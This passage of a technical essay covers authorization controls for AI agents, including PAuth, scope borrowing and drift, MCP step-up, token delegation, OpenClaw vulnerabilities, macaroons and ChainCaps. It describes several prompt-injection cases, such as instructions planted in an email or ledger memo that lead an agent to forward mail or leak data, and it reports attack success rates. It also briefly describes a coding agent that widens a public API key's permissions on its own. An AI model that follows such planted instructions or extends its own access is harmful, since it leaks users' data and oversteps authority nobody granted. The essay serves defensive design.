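Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that scopes can't solve this because they cover operators, such as "transfer money", but not operands, such as "$100 to Bob". Finer scopes wouldn't be enough because there are too many combinations of amounts and recipients, and some values don't exist yet when the user gives permission. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the card company reports the balance. General rules don't solve the problem either,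 since a $500 limit would let an agent pay $499 when the user said $100.

Their system, PAuth, derives permission from the task itself. In their main example, a user writes that if her Citi card balance is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. PAuth then works as follows:

1. The user signs the text, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. The bank never runs this program.
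3. Ordinary code extracts the part that leads to a call at that bank. Chase obtains a description of the payment it should expect: to the Citi account, for the Citi balance divided by four, provided the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that ties the number to this request.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase verifies the signature, tests the condition, divides 1,200 by four and accepts.

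If injected text leads the agent to request $301, or a payment to someone named John, the call doesn't match the description, and Chase asks the user whether she wants that payment.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It authorized only 71 of the tasks as originally worded, but all 100 after the researchers rewrote the unclear ones. When PAuth blocks a call, it asks the user for approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the question. Users of the coding agent mentioned earlier reportedly approved nearly all such prompts. PAuth should at least ask fewer questions, since 44 of the tasks needed three or more calls, and none of those calls needed approval in the rewritten versions.

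Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions were favourable, because most descriptions were clear and complete and all the necessary tools were available. They also trust each server's language model to translate the task correctly. They argue that a wrong translation would nearly always block a legitimate call, because it would match a harmful call only by coincidence. That is plausible for random errors, but the agent and the server both use language models to read the same sentence. If both misread it in the same way, the wrong call will match the server's translation.

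Every server involved also sees the full text of the task, including parts that don't concern it. PAuth leaves the servers to stop an agent from repeating an authorized call in another session, which is a serious omission when the call makes a payment.

Tasks that depend on free text are the hardest. If the user writes "send the report to the person Dana mentions in her email", only a language model can find the name, so the mail server can't predict the recipient and has to ask. The agent can avoid the question by putting the address into the task and having the user confirm the new wording. If an attacker planted that address in the email, the user's confirmation is the last chance to catch it.

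## What goes wrong when a tool uses a scope made for something else?

The subset check and the policy rules both depend on each tool declaring scopes that match what it does. A closed vocabulary can't guarantee this, and it can give developers a reason to declare the wrong scope.

Suppose a developer writes a fifth tool for the office assistant, export_mailbox, which packs a user's mail into an archive and sends it to an outside address, such as a law firm that needs the correspondence for a dispute. None of the six scopes describes this. Approval to add mail.export to the vocabulary takes two weeks, and the developer has promised the tool for Friday. The tool has to read mail anyway, so she declares R = {mail.read}.

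This makes mail.read a borrowed scope, meaning an existing scope that was defined for one kind of action but that a tool declares for another. The server registers the tool because the name is valid, and the assistant's call passes because mail.read is in G. If 400 employees each have an assistant with mail.read, one line of code lets all 400 send a whole mailbox to a stranger. Nobody granted this ability, and the list of grants has not changed. A reviewer who watches only for changes to G, or to the required sets of existing tools, will miss it.

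Dana's email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. It failed earlier because the assistant lacked mail.send, but the model can now follow it by calling export_mailbox. The deny rule for outside recipients doesn't apply, and the host doesn't ask the user for approval, because both safeguards check for mail.send. Even if scopes can only limit the user's authority, they don't prevent the export, because she may send her own mail wherever she likes.

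Other controls might still stop the export. A policy engine that permits tools one by one would block export_mailbox until someone added a rule for it. The mail system would not send the archive if the tool used the assistant's token, which lacks mail.send. But if the tool server sends the archive from its own account, the mail system receives only a valid read request.

### How Linux came to rely on CAP_SYS_ADMIN

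Linux developers faced this problem long before AI agents. A process running as root, the administrator account, traditionally bypasses all permission checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux 2.2 began to divide that power into capabilities, such as CAP_SYS_TIME for setting the clock. Capabilities resemble scopes that grant authority. Developers choose them from a fixed list, which had 36 entries in Linux 3.2.

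Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, explains how a developer picks a Linux capability for a new privileged feature. Reusing an existing capability usually makes sense, because a very long list of them would be hard to administer. But nobody coordinated these choices, and developers had little guidance. The developer knew that system administrators would use the feature, found a capability called CAP_SYS_ADMIN and chose it.

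Kerrisk counted the places in the kernel's source code that use a capability:

| Kernel | Code counted | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | All capabilities | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux 2.2 | Without drivers and non-x86 code | 23 | 147 | 15.6% |
| Linux 3.2 | Without drivers and non-x86 code | 167 | 552 | 30.3% |
| Linux 3.2 | Everything | 451 | 1,167 | 38.6% |

In a 2019 update in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*, Kerrisk put the share at just over 45% in Linux 5.2. These figures count places in the code, so they don't measure how dangerous each use is or how many programs need it. Still, a program that needs just one of these features must hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which also gives it many unrelated powers, such as mounting file systems and changing the machine's name. Kerrisk adds that an attacker can use it in several ways to obtain all the other capabilities.

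Even careful developers can end up borrowing a broad permission. One commenter who had added privileged operations wrote that he always went through the whole list of capabilities first and almost never found a better fit than CAP_SYS_ADMIN. He regarded it as the category for everything that didn't merit a capability of its own.

Borrowing CAP_SYS_ADMIN does a different kind of harm from borrowing mail.read. Because CAP_SYS_ADMIN is so powerful, a new feature adds little to what its holders can do, but every program that uses the feature must hold far more privilege than it needs. A new tool that borrows mail.read adds a serious power to a scope that many agents hold because it looks harmless. For this reason, another reader of Kerrisk's article preferred new features to go under CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Everyone knew it amounted to root, and he didn't want to search each new kernel for privileges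 his containers had gained through some other capability.

A developer who can't wait for a new scope should therefore borrow the stricter requirement. If export_mailbox required both mail.read and mail.send, the assistant couldn't call it, and the deny rule and the approval list would apply to agents that could call it. The scopes would still fit the tool poorly, because an agent trusted to send a few messages a day could send ten years of mail in one call.

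Requiring more authority than a task needs can lead people to work around the check. Corbet (2020), in *A crop of new capabilities*, describes software that saves a running process and later restores it with the same process ID. Choosing the ID required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which administrators were reluctant to grant. Some users instead created and killed processes until the right ID came up, and some Java developers removed the check from their kernels.

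### Splitting the capability while old programs keep working

Linux 5.8, released in 2020, moved some of these powers into two new capabilities. CAP_PERFMON covers performance monitoring. CAP_BPF covers many operations of BPF, a mechanism for running small programs inside the kernel, but it allows little on its own. A process also needs CAP_PERFMON to load a tracing program, and CAP_NET_ADMIN to load most kinds of networking program. Required sets of two capabilities let the kernel developers describe several kinds of action without inventing a capability for each. A few operations, such as going through all the BPF objects on a machine, still require CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

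Older programs held only CAP_SYS_ADMIN and would have failed if the kernel had stopped accepting it. The message that accompanies the code, Starovoitov's *bpf, capability* (2020), confirms that the separated operations also remain in CAP_SYS_ADMIN for backward compatibility. Kerrisk had proposed this approach eight years earlier. For a tracing program, the check becomes:

{CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON} ⊆ G or {CAP_SYS_ADMIN} ⊆ G

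Adding an alternative can only permit more calls, so the split alone didn't reduce any program's permissions. Administrators could then replace a broad grant with a narrower one, but had to do so program by program. Corbet reports that the original plan for CAP_BPF was to drop the old route. He would have liked performance monitoring to be removed from CAP_SYS_ADMIN too, but expected that to break existing systems.

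### When the owner of a scope changes what it covers

Even if no tool borrows a scope, the scope can drift, which means its owner adds operations to it after people have consented. Suppose all 400 employees have consented to mail.read, and the operator of the mail service then adds transcripts of their voicemail to the scope. The change is inside the mail service. No tool has changed its required set and no agent has a new scope, so a review of new tools wouldn't reveal it.

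A case involving Google's API keys comes close to this. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published in February 2026, describes what happened in three steps:

1. A developer created a key for Google Maps and pasted it into a public web page, as Google's instructions told her to. The key identified the project for billing, and Google said such keys weren't secret.
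2. Months or years later, a colleague enabled the interface to Gemini, Google's AI model, on the same project.
3. The old key now worked for Gemini too, and Google didn't warn anyone. A stranger could copy it from the page, open files that the project had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges.

Leon's team at Truffle Security searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys that could reach Gemini. One was on the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed. Truffle Security makes software for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from alarm about them, but the test was simple and others could repeat it.

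The financial damage is less certain. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) repeats one user's claim of $82,314 in charges over two days, but adds that nobody knew whether attackers had exploited this flaw.

Google first told Leon's team that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug after seeing examples from its own websites. According to a Google notice, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026, about seven months after the report. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) says Google planned to refuse all standard keys by September and replace them with keys that by default work only with Gemini.

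The person who published the key had no say in its new powers, just as the employees had no say over their voicemail. The parallel with scopes is imperfect, though, because an API key isn't a scope, no user had consented to a list of permissions, and the change took effect only when someone in the project enabled Gemini. An unrestricted key behaves more like a wildcard that the software expands at every call, so it covers any service the project enables later.

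People and programs can also extend a key's permissions deliberately. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, describes a coding agent that needs access to Gemini. The agent finds a public key in the app's configuration and adds Gemini to the services that key may call. The guide gives no figures on how often this happens, so it may be rare. This is borrowing rather than drift because the agent chose a credential made for something else.

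### Written definitions and reviews

The easiest remedy is to write down what each scope covers and excludes. For mail.read, the definition could be: "Covers returning messages to the agent that requested them. Excludes sending, forwarding or copying them to anyone else." The developer of export_mailbox and her colleagues could then see that the scope doesn't fit. The explicit exclusion matters because the word "read" doesn't specify where the messages may go afterwards.

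But someone must keep the definitions current, and ordinary code can't enforce an English sentence. Comments in the Linux source code were supposed to list the uses of each capability, but developers updated them only sporadically. In *RFC*, a request for comments from kernel developers, Kerrisk (2016) proposed more explicit advice for the manual. Less than three years later, his count for Linux 5.2 was higher than the one for Linux 3.2, though the share might have risen even faster without the advice.

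Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* now tells developers to avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN if at all possible and to look for an existing capability whose other uses resemble the new feature. It also suggests that if the new feature would be useless without features that already require a certain capability, it should require the same one. This rule would wrongly give export_mailbox the same scope as reading mail. A tool can't export mail without reading it, but most agents that read mail never need to export it. Before reusing a scope that many agents already hold, it is better to ask whether each of those agents should be able to use the new tool.

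A reviewer can answer that question if the server requires approval for every new pairing of tool and scope. For example, when export_mailbox is registered with the scope mail.read, the server checks its list of approved pairs, doesn't find this one, and shows the reviewer every agent that holds mail.read. Kerrisk recommended a similar check for Linux, using a script to monitor each release for new uses of capabilities. At the time, the developers of Linux 3.3 were adding 13 uses, mostly of CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and they averted one such use.

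In the example, the developer borrowed a scope because review was slow. If a new scope needs two weeks of approval and pairing a tool with an existing scope needs none, the company encourages the borrowing it wants to prevent. Both should go through the same review, with a quick answer for ordinary cases.

### A scope for every tool, or a split with fresh consent

If every tool had its own scope, no tool could borrow one. An agent would need a grant that names export_mailbox, and adding the tool would give no new access to agents that already held mail.read.

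Giving each tool its own scope makes the vocabulary as long as the list of tools. The coding assistant that could use about 40 GitHub tools with the single scope "repo" would need about 40 scopes, and every new tool would be unusable until someone granted another. The kernel developer Casey Schaufler, quoted by Corbet, warned that properly dividing CAP_SYS_ADMIN would produce "hundreds of capabilities" that nobody could manage. The Linux man-pages also advise against single-use capabilities and say that CAP_SYS_PACCT, which covers only process accounting, was probably a mistake. A scope for each tool also wouldn't prevent drift, since a tool's author can later add an operation to it.

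The list stays shorter if the company splits a scope only where its uses have different consequences. Here it would add mail.export and make it the required set of export_mailbox. It must then decide how to treat agents that already hold mail.read. Under the Linux rule, either scope would be enough, so nothing would break, but all 400 assistants could still export mailboxes. If the company accepts only mail.export, the tool stops working for everyone until users consent to the new scope.

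Breaking the tool is the better choice here. Linux administrators had often granted CAP_SYS_ADMIN so that a program could do what the new capabilities later covered, but nobody granted mail.read so that an assistant could export a mailbox. Removing the export therefore takes away nothing that anyone approved. The server's log shows which agents have used the tool, and the company needs to ask only those agents' users. An operator that wants to add voicemail can avoid the problem by creating mail.voicemail and leaving mail.read unchanged.

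### Testing what a tool does

All these remedies rely on the tool's developer describing it accurately. A company can check this by running the tool on an invented mailbox and recording every operation it performs. The tool passes if O ⊆ F(R), where O is the set of recorded operations and F(R) is the set of operations covered by the written definitions of the required scopes. export_mailbox fails because it sends a file to an outside address, which the definition of mail.read excludes.

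Testing a tool against its scope requires definitions precise enough to compare with a log, and it reveals only what the tool does during the test. For example, a tool might copy mail to an outsider only when the archive exceeds a certain size. If another company runs the tool server, a tester may see the server's response but not where else it sends the messages.

Detecting drift requires a different test, in which someone tries operations that a credential shouldn't allow. Leon's team used a key from a Google web page to request Gemini's list of models, and the request succeeded when it should have failed. A company could send a few such requests every night with a token that has only mail.read and raise an alarm when one that used to fail succeeds.

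### Do more scopes lead to careless approval?

The main objection to splitting scopes is that people stop reading long consent screens. A user shown 40 entries may approve them all, and then the narrow scopes protect her no better than a single broad one. The Linux sources support part of this, but they are about administrators managing the list rather than users approving it. The coding agent whose users approved 93% of its prompts is closer evidence, although those prompts appeared one at a time during the work.

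The objection is strong against giving every tool its own scope but much weaker against adding mail.export. An agent requests only the scopes it needs, so a longer vocabulary doesn't by itself make the consent screen longer. An assistant that never exports mail would show the same screen as before, and one that does would show an extra line that the user would want to see. Borrowing the read scope keeps the screen short, but the user sees only "read mail" and isn't told about the export.

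Splitting a scope can add entries to the vocabulary without adding protection. A commenter on Kerrisk's article argued that forty capabilities that each amount to root are no better than one. By the same reasoning, separate scopes for reading a message's subject and body add little if every agent that gets one also gets the other.

Grouping scopes can shorten the consent screen further. In LWN's comments, Serge Hallyn, who maintains the capabilities code, suggested a hierarchy in which a program could hold either a broad capability or the narrow ones beneath it. A consent screen could likewise show one entry for several scopes while the server still checks each one separately. But the groups need to be chosen as carefully as the scopes. If an entry called "Mail" contained both mail.read and mail.export, a user who approved it would give the assistant back the power to export the mailbox.

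## How may scopes be added or handed on while a task runs?

So far the office assistant's granted set has changed only when an administrator edited it. An agent can also gain scopes while it works by asking its user for more, but each addition needs fresh approval. It can hand scopes on to a sub-agent, another agent that does part of the task, but this is safe only if it already holds those scopes itself.

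### From a refusal to a new token

Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer Dana's email. It holds G = {mail.read, calendar.read, calendar.write}, so the server refuses send_message. The Model Context Protocol lets the client respond with a procedure called step-up authorization:

1. The server returns status code 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the scopes that the operation needs, here mail.send.
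2. The client forms the union of the scopes it requested earlier and the scopes in the error. Here that is {mail.read, mail.send, calendar.read, calendar.write}.
3. The client asks the authorization server for a token with these scopes. The user approves the request, and the server issues the token.
4. The client repeats the call. After a few failed attempts, it should treat the refusal as permanent.

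The client should also track its attempts for each operation so that it doesn't request the same scopes repeatedly. A client that acts for a user should try the procedure, but one that runs on its own credentials may give up immediately.

Step 2 uses the scopes the client requested, which may include some it was not granted. If the user once declined files.delete, the client will ask for it again at every later step-up. Another passage in the specification refers to previously granted scopes instead, and using those would avoid the repeated requests.

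Step-up also weakens a protection described earlier. When a planted line in Dana's email led the model to propose send_message, the missing scope blocked the call. With step-up, the same refusal produces a consent screen for mail.send, and the attack succeeds if Dana approves. She has just asked the assistant to deal with her mail, so the request will look reasonable. The host could help by showing her the call that caused the request, including the recipient.

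### Clients that replaced their scopes

Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes what happened at WunderGraph without the union in step 2. WunderGraph makes software that offers a company's data to agents as MCP tools. Soormally gave each tool its own scopes and tested them with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit.

The client connected with employees:read and fetched the list of employees. It then called a tool that updates an employee's mood, which requires employees:write. The browser opened for approval, then opened again, and kept doing so. The client had overwritten its old scopes with the one in the error, so each new token lacked the scope that the next call needed:

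| Call | Scope needed | Token if the client replaces scopes | Token if the client merges them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| get_employees | employees:read | employees:read | employees:read |
| update_employee_mood | employees:write | employees:write | Both |
| get_employees | employees:read | employees:read, after another approval | Both, with no further approval |

A retry limit would have ended the loop, but the agent would still have needed a new approval each time it switched between the two tools.

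The problem came partly from the specification at the time, which called for servers to include the client's existing scopes in the error. A client could therefore reasonably treat the list as complete. Soormally objected that another OAuth standard defines the list as the scopes necessary for the requested resource. A server that adds the client's earlier scopes has to inspect the client's token, and the error no longer shows what the operation requires. He proposed that clients combine the old and new scopes, and MCP's specification now makes this the client's responsibility. For clients that still replace their old scopes, WunderGraph's server has a setting that adds those scopes to the error.

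### A granted set that only grows

Merging fixes the loop, but it never removes anything. If C is the set of scopes in the error and the user approves, the new granted set is G ∪ C. After a series of tasks, the assistant holds every scope that any of them needed:

| Day | Task | Scopes the task needs | Scopes the assistant holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Summarise the inbox | mail.read | mail.read |
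| Tuesday | Answer Dana | mail.read, mail.send | mail.read, mail.send |
| Wednesday | Delete an old report | files.delete | mail.read, mail.send, files.delete |
| Thursday | Summarise the inbox | mail.read | mail.read, mail.send, files.delete |

Thursday's task is the same as Monday's, but an instruction hidden in an email could now make the agent send mail and delete files without any permission prompt. The set can also collect redundant scopes, because an agent that obtains a read-only scope and later a broader one that includes it will keep both.

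Short-lived access tokens aren't enough to shrink G, because many authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. Under the 2012 OAuth standard edited by Hardt, a client that names no scopes when it refreshes gets every scope the user originally granted. An access token that expires after an hour is therefore replaced by one that still includes files.delete. G shrinks only if the refresh token also expires or the client requests fewer scopes when it refreshes.

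A separate token for each task removes the accumulation altogether. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes credentials that expire no later than the task. When a task starts, the system limits its permissions to those allowed by all three of an approved template for this kind of task, the authority of the person who started it, and the authority of the agent service. The data owners' policies can narrow the permissions further. Step-up can't exceed this limit, so broader authority requires a new task with its own authorization. With such tokens, Thursday's summary would run with mail.read alone, and a request for files.delete would fail without prompting anyone.

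The agent's authority can also shrink during a task. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. Once the agent fetches the report, the system blocks further contact with the processor and the support desk before the model sees any of the data. When the agent later tries to follow an instruction in a ledger memo to attach the full account history to a support case, the system refuses the call.

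Silverlock presents a reference design with a worked example but no measurements. The design suits a nightly job better than an office assistant, because the job's template is known in advance. When a user can type any request, a person or program has to pick the template. If a language model picks it after reading the user's email, text planted in the email could influence the choice.

In *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), the user approves a broad set of scopes at the start, but the first access token carries only what the client needs immediately. The refresh token covers the rest, and the server tells the client which scopes those are. In one example, the first access token has only the `profile` scope and lasts an hour. When the client needs to make a payment, it uses the refresh token to get a five-minute access token with only `payments:write`, without another prompt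 to the user.

The narrow tokens reduce the damage if one leaks. They help much less against an agent that follows a planted instruction, because the client can fetch payments:write as soon as the model proposes a payment. The server may impose extra conditions then, but the proposal, an individual draft that no standards group has adopted, doesn't require any. An agent's access should therefore be judged by every scope its client can obtain without asking anyone, which here means the refresh token's scopes.

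### Handing scopes to a sub-agent

When an agent hands on authority, nobody new has approved anything, so the recipient must not end up with more than the giver had. Let H be the giver's scopes, Q the scopes requested for the sub-agent and N the scopes it receives. The rule is:

N ⊆ Q ∩ H

Suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent to arrange a meeting and requests {calendar.write, files.read} for it. The assistant doesn't hold files.read, so the sub-agent can receive at most calendar.write. The limit H prevents escalation, and the limit Q keeps the sub-agent from inheriting mail.read, which the assistant holds but didn't request for it. If every agent in a chain follows the rule, each agent's scopes are a subset of the previous agent's, so the tenth agent holds no scope that the first lacked.

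Scope hierarchies also apply when scopes are handed on, so a holder of GitHub's "repo" may hand on "public_repo". Each scope name must also mean the same thing for both parties. If the assistant acts for one employee and the sub-agent runs on its own credentials, mail.read could cover one mailbox for the assistant and all 400 for the sub-agent, and a check that compares names would still pass.

Hardt's standard requires the scopes in a refresh request to be a subset of those the user originally granted, and any new refresh token the server issues must have exactly the same scopes as the old one. A client therefore can't use an old refresh token to get mail.send if the user never approved it, and has to go through step-up instead.

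The upper limit on a refreshed token's scopes is the original grant, not the latest access token, so an assistant that narrows its access token to mail.read can go back to the full set at the next refresh. A sub-agent should therefore receive a narrow access token and never the refresh token. Parecki's draft has a safer default, in which a client that names no scopes gets the same ones as in its previous access token. It also allows the server to issue a narrower refresh token, but not a wider one.

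*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can present a token it already has to an authorization server and request a new one, including for delegation. This seems a natural way to equip a sub-agent, and the exchange can narrow a token's scopes, as Silverlock notes. But the server's own policy determines what it issues, so the exchange doesn't guarantee the subset rule. Authlete, whose product implements the standard, warns in *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard leaves out details necessary for a secure exchange.

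An operator who relies on token exchange should therefore add the comparison with H and test it, for instance by presenting a token with only mail.read and requesting mail.send. The new token can also name the acting agent and the agents before it, which helps anyone reading the log later but doesn't limit what the agent may do.

### Four flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Other devices connect to it through a gateway after an approval step called pairing, and their tokens carry scopes. Between March and June 2026, security databases published four flaws in how OpenClaw approved devices, issued their tokens or restored their scopes.

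The first was CVE-2026-32922. According to GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026), which summarises the project's own advisory, a caller with only the operator.pairing scope could obtain an operator.admin token for a device already approved for operator.admin. PT Security's *PT-2026-27151* attributes this to a missing check. The software compared the new token's scopes, N, with those approved for the device, D, but not with those of the caller, H. It tested N ⊆ D when it should have tested N ⊆ D ∩ H. Version 2026.3.11 added the missing comparison.

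The entry *CVE-2026-32922* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, adds that an attacker could use the administrator token to run code on connected machines. The flaw scores 9.9 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual severity scale, and 9.4 on version 4.0.

A similar gap turned up elsewhere in OpenClaw soon afterwards. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) describes a command for approving devices that didn't pass the caller's scopes to the approval check, so the check had no caller scopes to compare. Version 2026.3.28 fixed it.

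GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) reports that when OpenClaw replaced a device's token, the new token could have roles or scopes that had never gone through pairing approval. It rates the flaw 8.8 on the older severity scale, while OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) rates it 7.7 on the newer one. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.8. Software can prevent this kind of flaw by comparing both roles and scopes with the recorded approval each time it issues a replacement token.

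OSV's *CVE-2026-53852* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 2026.4.25, in which a request to pair a device again with no scopes skipped the containment guard, so the device could regain or keep broader scopes than intended. An empty request would be harmless if it produced a token with no scopes, but here, as in some designs discussed earlier, it could leave the sender with more. To rule out this kind of error, software should compare the scopes that the new token will actually carry, whatever the request contained.

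OSV rates the empty-list flaw at 2.3. Corgea's *Empty-scope device re-pairing could confuse caller scope containment*, a copy of the advisory text, lists it at 5.4 and says the practical impact depends on the configuration. OpenClaw trusts people who have logged in to operate the gateway, and the advisory recommends that users who don't trust each other not share a gateway.

The subset check on tool calls can't catch any of these errors. Once a device has a valid token with operator.admin, that scope is in G and every call that requires it passes, so the comparison has to happen when the software creates the token. OpenClaw had several routes to a token or an approval, including replacement and repeated pairing, and each needed its own correct check. Sending all of them through one function that always compares N with both limits would leave fewer places where the check could be forgotten.

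### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose holder can add limits but can't remove any. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2014) calls these limits caveats. Each caveat is a condition that a request must meet, such as a time limit or a particular operation.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon that allows only reading. Before the assistant hands it to a sub-agent, the assistant's software adds a second caveat, which limits it to messages from Dana:

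- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "sender = Dana")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable form and only the latest code. The assistant received s₁ from the service, so it can use s₁ as the key to calculate s₂. It then passes on s₂ without s₁. To remove the caveat about Dana, the sub-agent would need s₁, which it never received and can't derive from s₂.

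The mail service has K, so it can recalculate the whole chain. It accepts the macaroon only if the last code matches, and allows a request only if the request meets every caveat. Adding a looser caveat therefore has no effect. If one caveat sets a deadline of 15:00 and a later one says 23:00, the token still stops working at 15:00.

In one of the paper's examples, an online forum holds a macaroon for data blocks 100 to 500 at a storage service. Without contacting the storage service, the forum derives a macaroon for one of its users that covers only block 235, works only from one network address and expires a week earlier. Deriving tokens this way could help an agent that starts many short-lived sub-agents, because token exchange needs a request to the authorization server for each new token.

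A caveat can also require proof from another service, for instance that the user belongs to a certain group or that nobody has revoked the token. Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it within its caveats, and requiring such proof partly makes up for this weakness.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires K. Birgisson and colleagues call this a clear disadvantage and outline a public-key variant that avoids it. The service must also refuse a request if it doesn't understand one of the caveats. If it skipped the unknown caveat, a misspelt limit would fail open, like the misspelt deny rule earlier. Macaroons stop the recipient from widening a token, but they don't make the giver narrow it first, so an assistant that hands over its original macaroon gives the recipient everything that macaroon allows.

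### Limits that travel with the data

Handing on narrow tokens doesn't control what agents do with the information they obtain. Suppose the assistant gives one sub-agent only mail.read and another only mail.send. Both tokens follow the subset rule. But if the first sub-agent summarises a confidential message and the second emails the summary to a customer, confidential information has left the company without either sub-agent exceeding its scopes.

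Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this permission laundering. In their example, a single agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call is permitted, but the salary data is for internal use only.

Their system attaches a budget to every piece of data, meaning the set of operations through which it may still leave, such as showing it to the user or sending it to a particular web address. A proxy between the agent and the MCP servers keeps track of the budgets:

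1. Data from a source o starts with the budget Init(o), which the operator has defined.
2. When a tool t combines the inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output gets only what all the inputs and the tool's own limit allow: B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).
3. Before a call with an outside effect, the proxy checks that the effect is in the budget of every piece of data that contributed to the arguments.

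If salary data may only be shown to the user, while web data may be shown or sent, a summary of both may only be shown, so the proxy blocks an email containing that summary.

The paper proves that if the proxy allows such a call without a special exemption, the effect was in the initial budget of every source that contributed to the call. The proof follows the steps above. The claim is true of data fresh from a source, and each later step can only intersect budgets, so it can't add an effect that one of its inputs lacked. The same argument works for a chain of sub-agents, with tokens in place of data.

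Tracing the data through a language model is harder, because anything the model has read may influence what it writes. The proxy therefore keeps one budget for everything in the model's context and applies it to all later output. Once the model has read the salary file, it can't send even an unrelated message. Resetting this budget between tasks reduced wrongly blocked actions in difficult but harmless cases from 45% to 20%. A signed token can also allow an exception for one particular call, once.

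Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, running each task three times. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached, or helped to authorize, an operation outside its source's budget.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
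| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on this kind of failure, so the first column doesn't show how often agents leak data in ordinary work. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used channels the proxy couldn't inspect. For example, an agent could write a script that ran later or pass data between shell commands. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that all relevant data passes through the proxy.

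It also assumes correct manifests, the files that declare each source's budget and each tool's effects. The intersection rule cannot correct a manifest that lets salary data go to outsiders. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack and let every harmless task finish. Manifests written using a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive ones blocked 27.3% and let only half of the harmless tasks finish.

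## How can an agent be led to use authority that belongs to someone else?

An agent can hold exactly the scopes its user approved and still use them on behalf of a stranger, which makes it a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes how a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

### The compiler and the billing file

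The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also used a file in SYSX, called STAT, to record which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user entered that name as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL, found that it could, and let it overwrite the records.

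Hardy found no good way to fix the problem inside the compiler. It couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. If it refused only BILL, somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its permission for SYSX, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a particular write.

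### Passing the authority along with the name

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and permits its use. (Linux capabilities, despite the name, don't identify a particular file.) The compiler would have one capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability for it, so he can't pass one to the compiler.

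The scope mail.send permits a kind of action, but the model writes the recipient and the text as separate arguments. This puts the assistant in much the same position as the compiler.

The alternative is to keep ordinary names and check the permissions of whoever made the request. Tymshare tried this by adding a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. Opening BILL with the user's authority would have failed. Hardy was still dissatisfied, because some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and the call covered only authority over files.

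In recent designs, an agent acts with the permissions of the person making the request. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent can open it, but should refuse because she can't. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends this to a chain of delegation by limiting the agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain shares.

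That limit can't apply to everything a program does. Tymshare had to protect STAT from its users as well, so a compiler with only the shared permissions couldn't have recorded its statistics. Someone has to decide whose authority applies to each operation.

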